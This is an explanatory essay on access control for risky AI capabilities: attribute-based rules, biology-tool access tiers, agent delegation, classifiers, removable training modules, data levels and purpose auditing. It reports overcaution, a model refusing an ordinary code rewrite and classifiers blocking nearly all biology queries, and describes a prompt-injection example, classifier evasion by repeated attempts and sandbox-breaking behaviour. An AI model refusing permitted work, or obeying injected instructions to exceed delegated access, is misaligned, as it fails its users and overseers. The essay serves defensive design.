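Carter and Butchello borrowed from similar checks at companies that make DNA to order. For risky orders, those companies often go further by asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. A DNA company ships physical material, whereas an AI tool supplies only a design.

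Nearly all these checks would fit into ABAC as attributes, with the tool's risk level and the form of access as attributes of the resource. But a person has to judge many of them first. For example, a decision point can only test whether a reviewer has recorded that an explanation was "reasonable". Carter and Butchello accept that the decisions ultimately rest on reviewers' good-faith judgement.

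The checks for a "reason" mostly concern who the user is. A published virologist with a government ID would pass nearly all of them without explaining why they wanted the tool. Only the project checks cover the planned work in detail, and the framework requires them only for people who want to download the highest-risk models.

### Researchers whom the checks leave out

Measures of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer, poorer or less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. This was a central concern among the people Carter and Butchello interviewed.

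A virologist at a two-year-old institute in Malawi might have no recent publications, work on a small local budget instead of a research grant, and use a personal e-mail address because the institute's server is unreliable. Each of these facts would count against an application for access, though none makes the virologist more dangerous. If a new virus appeared nearby, refusing this researcher could also do more harm than refusing one of several hundred applicants in Boston.

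Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted people rather than automated checks to assess the evidence. Another stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. The framework therefore lets applicants show an affiliation in several ways and recommends that platforms publish their criteria and apply them consistently.

The drawback of flexibility is that an impostor can also write a reasonable explanation. Reviewing explanations also takes time, and small developers may have few staff to do it. A shared platform could handle reviews for many tools. Funders or research networks could run such platforms for groups whose members they already know, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has committed to one for its own tools. But newcomers may not belong to such a group. Some foreign researchers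 might also distrust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said that some scientists may fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

Hosted access looks like the most promising remedy. It reduces the evidence all users need at each risk level above the lowest, so reviewers don't have to make exceptions. It also spares the institute in Malawi the cost of computers and specialist staff to run the model. It helps least with the most dangerous tools, where even hosted users must show a link to the scientific community.

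### Old and mismatched attributes

An attribute may no longer be true by the time a rule checks it. Suppose an engineer leaves the hospital. The personnel office takes up to three days to update its records, the hospital sends changes to the developer once a day, and the developer stores each answer for a week. The engineer could keep access for up to 11 days (3 + 1 + 7), even though every component works as intended.

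The developer could shorten the delay by checking the hospital's records at every request. But then a failure at the hospital would stop all access, even during an attack that takes down the staff directory, when the security team needs help. The 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues recommends keeping a recent copy of important attributes for such emergencies. For a restricted capability, a sensible compromise would be to store the hospital's answers for about a day and have the hospital report staff departures immediately.

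Organisations may also use different terms for the same thing. In an example from both guides, one organisation's "Job Lead" is another's "Task Lead". A rule that accepts only one title will wrongly refuse people with the other, so the two organisations have to agree on a term or keep a table of equivalents.

A rule can also admit people it should refuse, which is harder to notice than a wrongful refusal because the people admitted have no reason to complain, while those refused usually do. For example, one body may certify penetration testers after a two-day practical examination, while another certifies anybody who attends a course. If both report the value "certified", the exploit rule will treat the two groups alike. Naming the accepted issuers in the rule prevents this, provided that somebody has compared their standards.

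### Borrowed accounts and AI agents

ABAC assumes that a separate sign-in system has correctly identified the user. If an engineer lends an account to a friend, the attributes in the developer's records still correctly describe the engineer, so the decision point permits the friend's requests. Requiring a hardware security key makes the account harder to steal remotely, but the engineer can lend the key as well.

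AI agents make this problem more common, because people have good reasons to let an agent act for them. For example, an engineer might ask one to test the booking system overnight. Hu and colleagues allow software to be a subject, as a "non-person entity". They add that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform it. If the agent signs in as the engineer, it may be hard to tell who that person or organisation is.

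Suppose the hospital's register lists forty systems, and the agent needs only one. While it works, the agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to examine the payroll system. The examination rule permits the request because payroll is on the register and the engineer is allowed to test it.

A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and a record of what the engineer has delegated, such as "examine the booking system until 6 a.m.". The decision point then permits a request only if the engineer could make it and the delegation covers it. In set notation:

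    agent's rights = engineer's rights ∩ delegated rights

The payroll request now fails because the engineer never delegated payroll access to the agent. The engineer's sign-in system should issue the delegation, because an agent that could write delegations could expand its own access. The developer should also log both identities, so that an investigator can tell the engineer's actions from the agent's.

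ACAL already has some of what this requires. It defines separate categories for the subject that requests access, an intermediary, the recipient of the results, the program code and the machine. A policy could treat the engineer as the requester and the agent as the intermediary. But ACAL requires systems to support only the requester category.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to describe, because a request can normally contain only one entry in each category and ACAL does not preserve the order of an attribute's values. If the engineer's agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which passes some of it to a third, the developer would have to define extra categories or some other structure to record who instructed whom.

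None of this helps if the developer can't tell that an agent is present. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting a tool and making basic checks on users could make language models and other bots less likely to reach it. That seems right for a bot that has to open its own account, but an agent using a real scientist's account would pass the same checks as the scientist.

### Which requirements attributes can express

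ABAC can express most of the requirements that the AI developers share. Identity, organisation, approved models, authorised targets and individual need can all be attributes, as long as somebody keeps the records. A rule can enforce an expiry date by comparing it with today's date. It can also require secure sign-in, because ACAL has a standard attribute for the method a user signed in with. A government order that suspends a model can be a condition of the environment. To revoke an approval, the developer changes its value to withdrawn, and the next request fails.

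Legitimate work is harder to test with a rule. The rule can check for a certificate, a relevant mission or a reviewer's approval, but these are only signs of legitimacy. Permitted use is harder still to test, because the rule has to rely on the user's stated purpose.

The largest gap in these rules is their limited control over what happens after the decision. A rule can restrict who first receives the results, but not whom the recipients share them with. ACAL's obligations can make the enforcement point write a log entry or send a notice, but they can't make the hospital report misuse it discovers a month later. Revocation takes effect only when the decision point next evaluates a request. If the engineer's agent makes a single request at 10 p.m. that starts eight hours of work, and the developer withdraws the approval at 11 p.m., the rules don't stop the agent from finishing the work.

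## Identifying the capability that a rule protects

The attribute rule for the hospital team tested whether the requested capability was "flaw-finding". That kind of test is trivial for a file, because a file has a name and every byte either belongs to it or doesn't.

Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as reviewing a colleague's code, so any component that sorts requests by capability will sometimes misclassify them. Classical access control has many failure modes, but it differs from the AI case mainly in that the object being requested is rarely uncertain.

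In *Fable is not a useful model*, genomics researcher Patro (2026) describes running into this problem soon after Fable 5 came out. Patro asked Fable to plan a rewrite of salmon, a program that measures gene activity from sequencing data, in the programming language Rust. Fable immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to an older model. The task was to translate genetics code, so the request could reasonably be classified as either programming or genetics.

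### Wybitul's framework

In a 2025 proposal, Wybitul tries to identify capabilities by category of knowledge. The system would refuse ambiguous requests by default, and users could unlock particular categories by proving who they are.

The developer first defines *content categories*, which are groups of sensitive topics sorted by field and risk. Experts could start from existing schemes, such as laboratory biosafety levels. These schemes usually rate whole organisms or compounds, but a question to a model often concerns something smaller, so the experts would have to split each entry into pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used for harmless or harmful purposes. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves, which suggests that such splitting is sometimes possible.

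Each category then gets a verification requirement. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An ID check costs under $2 per user. It would mostly serve to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

While the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the text falls into a restricted category. If it does and the user lacks the right credential, the system's next step depends on the risk and on how certain the classification is. In a clear case, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would open the category. In a doubtful case, it might let the model finish, keep a fuller log and review the answer before the user sees it. The system could also increasingly restrict users who repeatedly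 break the rules. A plain "true" or "false" from the decision point can't express all this, though the instruction to log could be sent as an obligation.

Wybitul argues that people whom current systems wrongly refuse can only benefit from the framework. If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, these users gain an option and lose nothing. Stopping harmful answers that currently get through has a greater downside, because the developer must require verification for material that is now available without it.

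To gauge that burden, Wybitul estimated that a very crude system requiring verification for every query related to pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a keyword search of topic labels in the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised conversations with Claude. The keywords were broad (one was "neuro"), and the data covered only the Free and Pro versions of the Claude app, so the true share could be higher or lower. The burden would also be very uneven, since a virology laboratory might encounter the system in nearly every conversation while most users would never notice it.

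Wybitul proposed the framework but did not test it experimentally. Its hardest part is the classification step, for which Wybitul suggests three methods: separate models, specialised modules inside one model, and classifiers that run alongside the model. Researchers have since tested versions of all three.

### Separate models

The surest way to keep a capability from a user is to serve a model that never learned it. The developer trains one model for the public without the relevant text and another for approved users with it. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, can then recover little of the capability from the public model.

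This approach requires a full training run for every combination of capabilities the developer wants to offer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls it the gold standard but prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

Filtering also requires labeling the training data, which raises the boundary problem again at an earlier stage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter that catches 98% of hazardous biology text. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding over 8% of the training data. A model trained on the remainder would also know less about harmless biology.

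### Removable modules

Roland and colleagues tried to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model learns from them only some of the time. When it trains on general text, the shared part always learns, and the method occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge.

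This would suit access control well because the developer could look up which modules a user may have and run the model with only those, without working out what each request is about. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The modules have names and boundaries, so each could have a column in an access matrix.

To measure a model's capability in a field, Roland and colleagues compare it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text in that field as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to retain, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to remove, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

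Small models spend much of their training learning ordinary language, which helps them predict text on any topic. This can explain a score as high as 0.61 on something the model has supposedly lost. Roland and colleagues also use it to explain why the gap between kept and removed knowledge widened as they scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

They also trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched five filtered models with a fifth as much training. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed fields against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). Filtering treats unlabelled text as general text, so the model still learns the sensitive material. In GRAM, a module that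 has begun to specialise seems to absorb similar unlabelled text.

Further training on the missing subject can restore removed knowledge, which matters most when attackers have the model's weights. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, using a related method that made training about 6% less efficient. The model needed 92 million words or word fragments of biology text to regain the knowledge. A model trained with simple filtering needed 85 million, and one that had been through another method's attempt to erase biology after training needed 13 million. In this test, removal by module was about as durable as never having learned the subject.

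It is less clear that modules would work for the hospital's flaw-finding ability. The cybersecurity module in GRAM learned from research papers, while the shared part of the model learned from a large amount of ordinary code. A capable model could probably learn to find flaws from the code alone. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their largest model was far smaller than a leading commercial one.

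### Classifiers

A classifier leaves the capability in the model and tries to detect requests or answers that use it. Developers can add a classifier to an existing model and update it without retraining the model, which partly explains why they rely on classifiers so much. But an attacker who gets past the classifier can use the full capability. Classifiers also have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the models they monitor, and Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit this gap.

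The extra computing that classifiers need has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that its system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A check on the model's internal activity, which needs very little computing, covers every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the older design used for comparison.

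Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the system, testers found one serious weakness but no single technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The 0.05% counts every flag, right or wrong, so the share of queries wrongly flagged can't be higher. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through, which nobody knows for real traffic. The system also targeted requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower category than "virology" or "penetration testing". Errors may be concentrated among scientists, since the low-compute first-stage check, tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with.

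Fable's classifiers have to draw a wider boundary. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
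| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, managing patches, translating code into more secure languages | Allow |

Patro's rewrite seems to belong in the last row, since Rust prevents some common security errors. But Fable has separate classifiers for biology, and a request that is harmless under one scheme can still trigger a classifier under another.

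The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other models can do. By December, several public models might be able to find a flaw that only Fable could find in July, and Anthropic would then want Fable to find and fix it. No classifier can be used to determine what other models can do from the text of a request. It may also be impossible to tell how hard a flaw is to find before the model has found it.

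Anthropic handles the uncertainty with a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at security work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with a margin so wide that almost all biology queries were blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release for everybody by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model.

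*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a later version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls as strong as before. Both reductions are large, but neither figure measures what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

Developers could instead train the model to take a user's verified credentials into account. Wybitul thinks this is possible in theory but would probably be more opaque and harder to change than a separate check. An auditor can read a rule that requires a biosafety certificate, but would find it much harder to confirm that a model has learned to follow one.

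### How many flags are right?

The error rates in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 8,500 (0.85%) draw on a restricted capability. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

    right flags  = 0.95 × 8,500    = 8,075
    missed       = 8,500 − 8,075   = 425
    wrong flags  = 0.005 × 991,500 ≈ 4,958

About 38% of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier makes a mistake on only one ordinary request in 200. Ordinary requests are so numerous that a small error rate still produces thousands of mistakes. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

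| Assumptions | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8,075 | 4,958 | 62% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.05% of ordinary requests | 8,075 | 496 | 94% |
| Only 850 requests draw on the capability | 808 | 4,996 | 14% |

The last row shows a problem for anyone who wants to restrict as little as possible. A narrower category inconveniences fewer people, but most of its flags will be mistakes unless the classifier also becomes more accurate.

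Access control reduces the harm from wrong flags. An approved researcher gets an answer whether or not the flag is right, and other users can apply for verification or accept an answer from a weaker model. Access control doesn't catch the 425 missed requests, though. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of not being flagged, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds that at least one succeeds. That is a good reason to count each user's flags as well as act on each one.

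### When permitted answers add up

A system that classifies every answer correctly can still reveal restricted information. Suppose a hospital lets its staff look up any colleague's shift. No single shift is sensitive, but someone who collects all of them learns when each ward is nearly empty. Computer scientists call this the *aggregation problem*. Similarly, a user might ask an AI model a series of ordinary questions whose answers together amount to something the developer would have refused to provide.

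Wybitul proposes restricting the ingredients. If the individual questions fall into a category that requires a credential, an attacker has to obtain the credential first. This works when the ingredients are specialised. But Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that harmless work also needs, and the developer can't reasonably restrict all of them.

The other approach is to make each decision depend on what the user has already received. David Brewer and Michael Nash published the best-known version in 1989 as the *Chinese Wall* model, named after the barriers that financial firms put between departments with conflicting interests. Their example is a consultant who advises several companies. The model groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict class. At first the consultant may read any company's files. After reading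 one bank's files, the consultant may no longer read a rival bank's files but may still read an oil company's.

A second rule covers writing. If the consultant could copy the first bank's secrets into the oil company's files, a colleague who works for the rival bank and the oil company could read them there. The model therefore stops the consultant from writing to one company's files after reading another's, unless somebody has disguised the information so that it no longer identifies the company.

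An AI developer could adapt the first rule. Let H(u) be the set of sensitive topics on which user u has already received answers, and let c be the topic of the new request. The developer lists the combinations that nobody should assemble without approval, and the rule becomes:

    allow(u, c) = no listed combination is contained in H(u) ∪ {c}

The Chinese Wall is the special case in which every listed combination is a pair of competing companies.

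The adaptation is harder to enforce than the original. Brewer and Nash could assume that each file carried its company's name, but here a classifier has to identify the topics. If it recognises each topic 95% of the time, it will record all three topics in a combination only about 86% of the time (0.95³). Somebody also has to write the list of combinations, which would itself be dangerous. And an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, or look up some of the answers in a library.

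The system also needs a record of each user's earlier requests. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, so a rule that relied on those records would miss an attacker who spread requests over a longer period. The developer could keep only a list of topics for each user, which would be less intrusive than keeping whole conversations, though still revealing. Treating an organisation as one user would stop colleagues from pooling their answers, but a large research institute would soon collect every combination on the list through legitimate work. A scientist who has learned too much has no obvious substitute, unlike a consultant whose firm can send a colleague to the rival bank. It would therefore make more sense for a completed combination to trigger a review than an automatic refusal.

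### Labelling the training data

It may be easier to control the data that gives a model its capability, because a dataset is a file or a collection of files and older methods of access control apply to it directly. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposed five *Biosecurity Data Levels* for this purpose.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define the levels by what a model could learn from the data:

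| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans |
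| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

BDL-0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten at higher levels. These controls include hardware keys, download limits, and logs of who used which data. For especially sensitive data, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way in England. Such an environment would also have to stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights could contain much of what the models learned from that data.

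There is some evidence that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on some data of the kind that had been left out, its predictions improved. This shows how easily filtering can be reversed, and it strengthens the case for controlling the data as well as the model.

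The scheme assumes that a capability depends on closely related data. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already use genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If models become good enough at generalising from less sensitive data, the levels will need to be redrawn.

The proposal covers only new data. Yassif, writing for NTI, thinks that trying to withdraw data that is already public would probably fail and could harm research, but that most of the data for future biological models doesn't exist yet. How much of this future data to control is still an open question. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. A hurried decision to lift them could release some of the most sensitive data in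 the scheme.

Scientists would need a reason to cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, observes that promotion committees reward open code and openly released models, and that most wouldn't consider a managed release comparable. The commentary discusses Carter and Butchello's framework for AI tools, but a researcher who restricts access to a dataset would probably face the same problem.

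Data levels would make little difference to the hospital's security team or the people trying to attack it, because models learn to find software flaws partly from ordinary source code, much of which is already public.

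## Defining what it means to act for a purpose

Even when a developer identifies the requested capability correctly, they still need to know the engineer's purpose to tell whether the hospital's approval covers the request. Applying a rule about purposes requires some definition of what makes an action *for* one purpose rather than another.

Much of the formal work on this question comes from privacy research, because privacy laws often limit the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data. HIPAA, the US law on medical information, lets hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not for gossip.

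### Purpose labels

*Purpose-based access control* compares the purpose claimed for a request with the purposes allowed for the resource. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific. Each data item has *intended purposes*, which consist of a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Each request has an *access purpose*, a single node in the tree.

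A tree for the hospital team might look like this:

    Security work
    ├── Defence
    │   ├── Own systems
    │   └── Suppliers' systems
    └── Research
        ├── Publication
        └── Sale of flaws

Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it on the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. The system grants a request if it passes both parts of this test:

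    access purpose ∈ allowed purposes and their descendants
    access purpose ∉ prohibited purposes, their descendants and their ancestors

Suppose the developer allows "Defence" for the flaw-finding ability and prohibits "Suppliers' systems".

| Access purpose | In the allowed set? | In the prohibited set? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own systems | Yes | No | Grant |
| Suppliers' systems | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
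| Defence | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Publication | No | No | Refuse |

The system refuses "Defence", even though the developer explicitly allowed it, because an engineer who claims only "Defence" could be working on a supplier's system. The engineer has to be more specific. When the two lists conflict, the prohibition takes precedence, so prohibiting "Security work" would block every request.

The test takes very little computing. An earlier report by the same researchers, *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004), reduced it to two operations on strings of bits. A user would state the purpose by adding a phrase such as "FOR marketing" to a database query. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) later added purposes that are allowed only under certain conditions.

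However, the model relies on the label the engineer supplies. The 2005 version checks only that the engineer's role is allowed to claim that purpose. Byun and colleagues had already acknowledged that relying on stated purposes "requires complete trust on the users".

Even an honest user may not know what a purpose label covers. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) gives the example of a company that collects e-mail addresses for "communication". The company could use them for billing, which most customers would prefer, or for marketing. "Defence" is similarly vague. An engineer might sincerely apply it to breaking into an attacker's server to delete stolen patient records.

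### Purposes as plans

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, tried to define what purpose labels mean. Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible.

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice and says this was for a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects it was for the fee.

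The auditor can't determine the purpose from the result of the analysis, because a test can be for treatment even if it fails to produce a diagnosis. The auditor also can't require that sending the record was necessary. If the physician could have ordered an MRI scan instead, neither sending the record nor ordering the scan was necessary, yet either would have been for diagnosis.

Tschantz and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement, *non-redundancy*. An action is redundant if the rest of the plan, unchanged, would serve the purpose just as well without it. Sending the record is redundant if the X-ray already shows what is wrong and a second opinion would add nothing.

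To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when outcomes are uncertain:

    m = ⟨S, A, t, r, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of available actions.
- t gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- r(s, a) is a score for how well action a, taken in state s, serves the purpose.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later benefits count for less.

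The purpose enters the model through r, so the same situation can have one set of scores for treatment and another for profit. A strategy σ chooses an action for every state. Its value from state s is:

    V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ × Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) × V(σ, s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value is the immediate score plus the average discounted value of everything that follows. An optimal strategy has the highest possible value from every state.

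Discounting rules out pointless actions that delay a benefit, but not those that come after the last benefit, because they don't lower the score. The model therefore includes a *Stop* action, which scores zero and ends the activity permanently. If two optimal strategies take the same steps until one stops, the definition excludes the longer one as redundant.

### When a demonstration is for defence

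Suppose the AI model reports a possible flaw in the hospital's appointment-booking system. An engineer could repair it at once, but a repair based on an unconfirmed report may miss the real cause, so it gets a defence score of 6. The engineer could instead first write a working exploit to confirm that the flaw is real. The exploit scores 0 itself but raises the repair's score to 10. These scores and the discount factor of 0.9 are invented.

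    repair at once           = 6
    demonstrate, then repair = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The best plan includes the demonstration, and removing it would lower the score, so the demonstration is for defence.

This remains true if the demonstration might fail. Suppose each attempt works 80% of the time and the engineer can try again. The value V of the plan then satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives about 8.8. This is still more than 6, so even a failed attempt is for defence.

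Now suppose the team has repaired the flaw and confirmed that the repair works. The engineer asks for another exploit for the old version. This adds nothing to the hospital's defence, and stopping would serve the purpose equally well, so the new demonstration is redundant and not for defence. (Other hospitals may still be running the old version, which is a good reason for the developer to care.)

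The answer depends on the numbers. If attackers were already using the flaw, delay would do much more harm. With a discount factor of 0.5, demonstrating first would be worth only 5, so the engineer should repair the system at once, and the same demonstration would not be for defence. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a developer and a hospital could disagree about them in good faith.

### What an audit can prove

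An auditor can see what the engineer did but not what they planned. Tschantz and colleagues therefore compare L, the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, with N(p), the set of behaviours that somebody planning for purpose p might show. If the two sets have no behaviours in common, the engineer was not planning for p.

The consequence depends on whether the rule is "only for" or "not for". An "only for" rule lists the allowed purposes and excludes all others, as HIPAA does for medical records. A "not for" rule prohibits a particular purpose, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of customers' e-mails for marketing.

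| Rule | L and N(p) have nothing in common | L and N(p) overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only for p | Violation proved | Inconclusive |
| Not for p | Compliance proved | Inconclusive |

So an auditor can prove that someone broke an "only for" rule, but not that they followed it. The reverse is true for a "not for" rule.

The auditing algorithm goes through the log one action at a time. It gives each action a value, which is its immediate score plus the discounted value of the best possible continuation. It flags an action if another would have been worth more, or if the action is worth nothing and isn't Stop. Suppose the log shows that the engineer demonstrated the flaw, repaired it, and demonstrated it again:

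| Logged action | Its value for defence | Best value available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate | 9 | 9 | Accept |
| Repair | 10 | 10 | Accept |
| Demonstrate again | 0 | 0 | Flag as redundant |

The last action proves that the engineer broke the rule that allows the ability only for defence. In the physician's case, the auditor can prove a violation if the X-ray was clear, because sending it away only delayed the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it away was best for the patient and also earned the physician a fee, so the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

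Suppose the hospital engineer secretly wants to attack another hospital that uses the same booking system. A working exploit is worth 9 to that plan. Repairing the system at the engineer's own hospital is worth 1, because it makes the engineer look innocent.

| State of the flaw | Action | Score for defence | Score for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Demonstrate | 0 | 9 |
| Suspected | Repair | 6 | 1 |
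| Demonstrated | Repair | 10 | 1 |
| Repaired | Demonstrate again | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's best plan is to demonstrate the flaw, repair it and stop, which is worth 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.9. The defender's best plan is the same, so no one can tell from a log of these actions, however detailed, whether the engineer had the attacker's purpose or the defender's. Philosophers call this *underdetermination* of the purpose by the behaviour.

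A longer log helps only if it includes a point where the two plans differ. Here that point is the attack on the other hospital, which neither the developer nor the engineer's employer is likely to have in its records.

Tschantz and colleagues aren't very troubled by this limit, because someone whose log fits the allowed purpose is at least "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is a fair response in the physician's case, where the patient got the right test. It is much less reassuring for an exploit, because the harm comes later and the log doesn't cover it.

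They also advise auditors to look only for logs that fit a prohibited purpose and don't fit an allowed one. This is sensible when time is short, but it would miss an attacker who is careful to act in ways that also fit an allowed purpose.

Even a proved violation depends on an accurate log and an accurate model of the engineer's options. AI agents make the log harder to complete because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services. People also plan poorly, and Tschantz and colleagues accept that their method holds them to unrealistically high standards. The algorithm can't distinguish an engineer who repeats a demonstration by mistake, or to train a colleague, from one who is collecting exploits. When it flags an engineer, it is therefore better to ask for an explanation than to revoke access automatically.

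The method may be more useful for writing rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician choosing between reading the records of possible future patients and studying general medical literature. If the chance of seeing a particular patient was 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it helped about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A manager could turn this into a simple rule against reading a record without some reason to expect the patient. Similarly, a developer could tell the hospital not to request new exploits for a flaw once it has confirmed that the flaw is fixed.

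Detailed models require a lot of computation. One audit with 16,250 states took about 4 to 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time, and a realistic model of a hospital's network would have far more states.

### How people use the word "purpose"

Earlier methods often assumed that an action is for a purpose only if it actually furthers that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people to find out whether they judge an action's purpose that way or by the planning behind it.

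The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 each. After excluding 20 of the 207 respondents for getting two or more simple factual questions wrong, they had 187. Each participant read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's rule allowed this only for treating the patient. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the specialist either succeeded or failed.

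| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded? | "Obeyed the rule" | "Did not obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | No | 17% | 79% |

The remaining participants answered "I don't know". The goal had a very large effect on participants' answers. The outcome had a small effect: when the goal was to cut costs, the share who thought the case worker had obeyed rose from 17% to 24% if the treatment was successful.

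This is good evidence that the planning account is closer to ordinary usage than the older assumption. The results may overstate the difference, though, because every story mentioned a plan, which Tschantz and colleagues note could have prompted participants to think in terms of plans. The survey also told participants the case worker's goal, which an auditor would not know.

### Using information for a purpose

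The recipient of an AI model's answer can use the information in it without doing anything that appears in a log. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the planning account to rules about what people may do with information they already have.

Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. It can choose from three advertisements. One scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a compromise scores 7 with everyone. If the network knew the visitor's gender, it would show the advertisement that scores 9. If it didn't know, and half its visitors were women, either targeted advertisement would average 6, so it would show the compromise.

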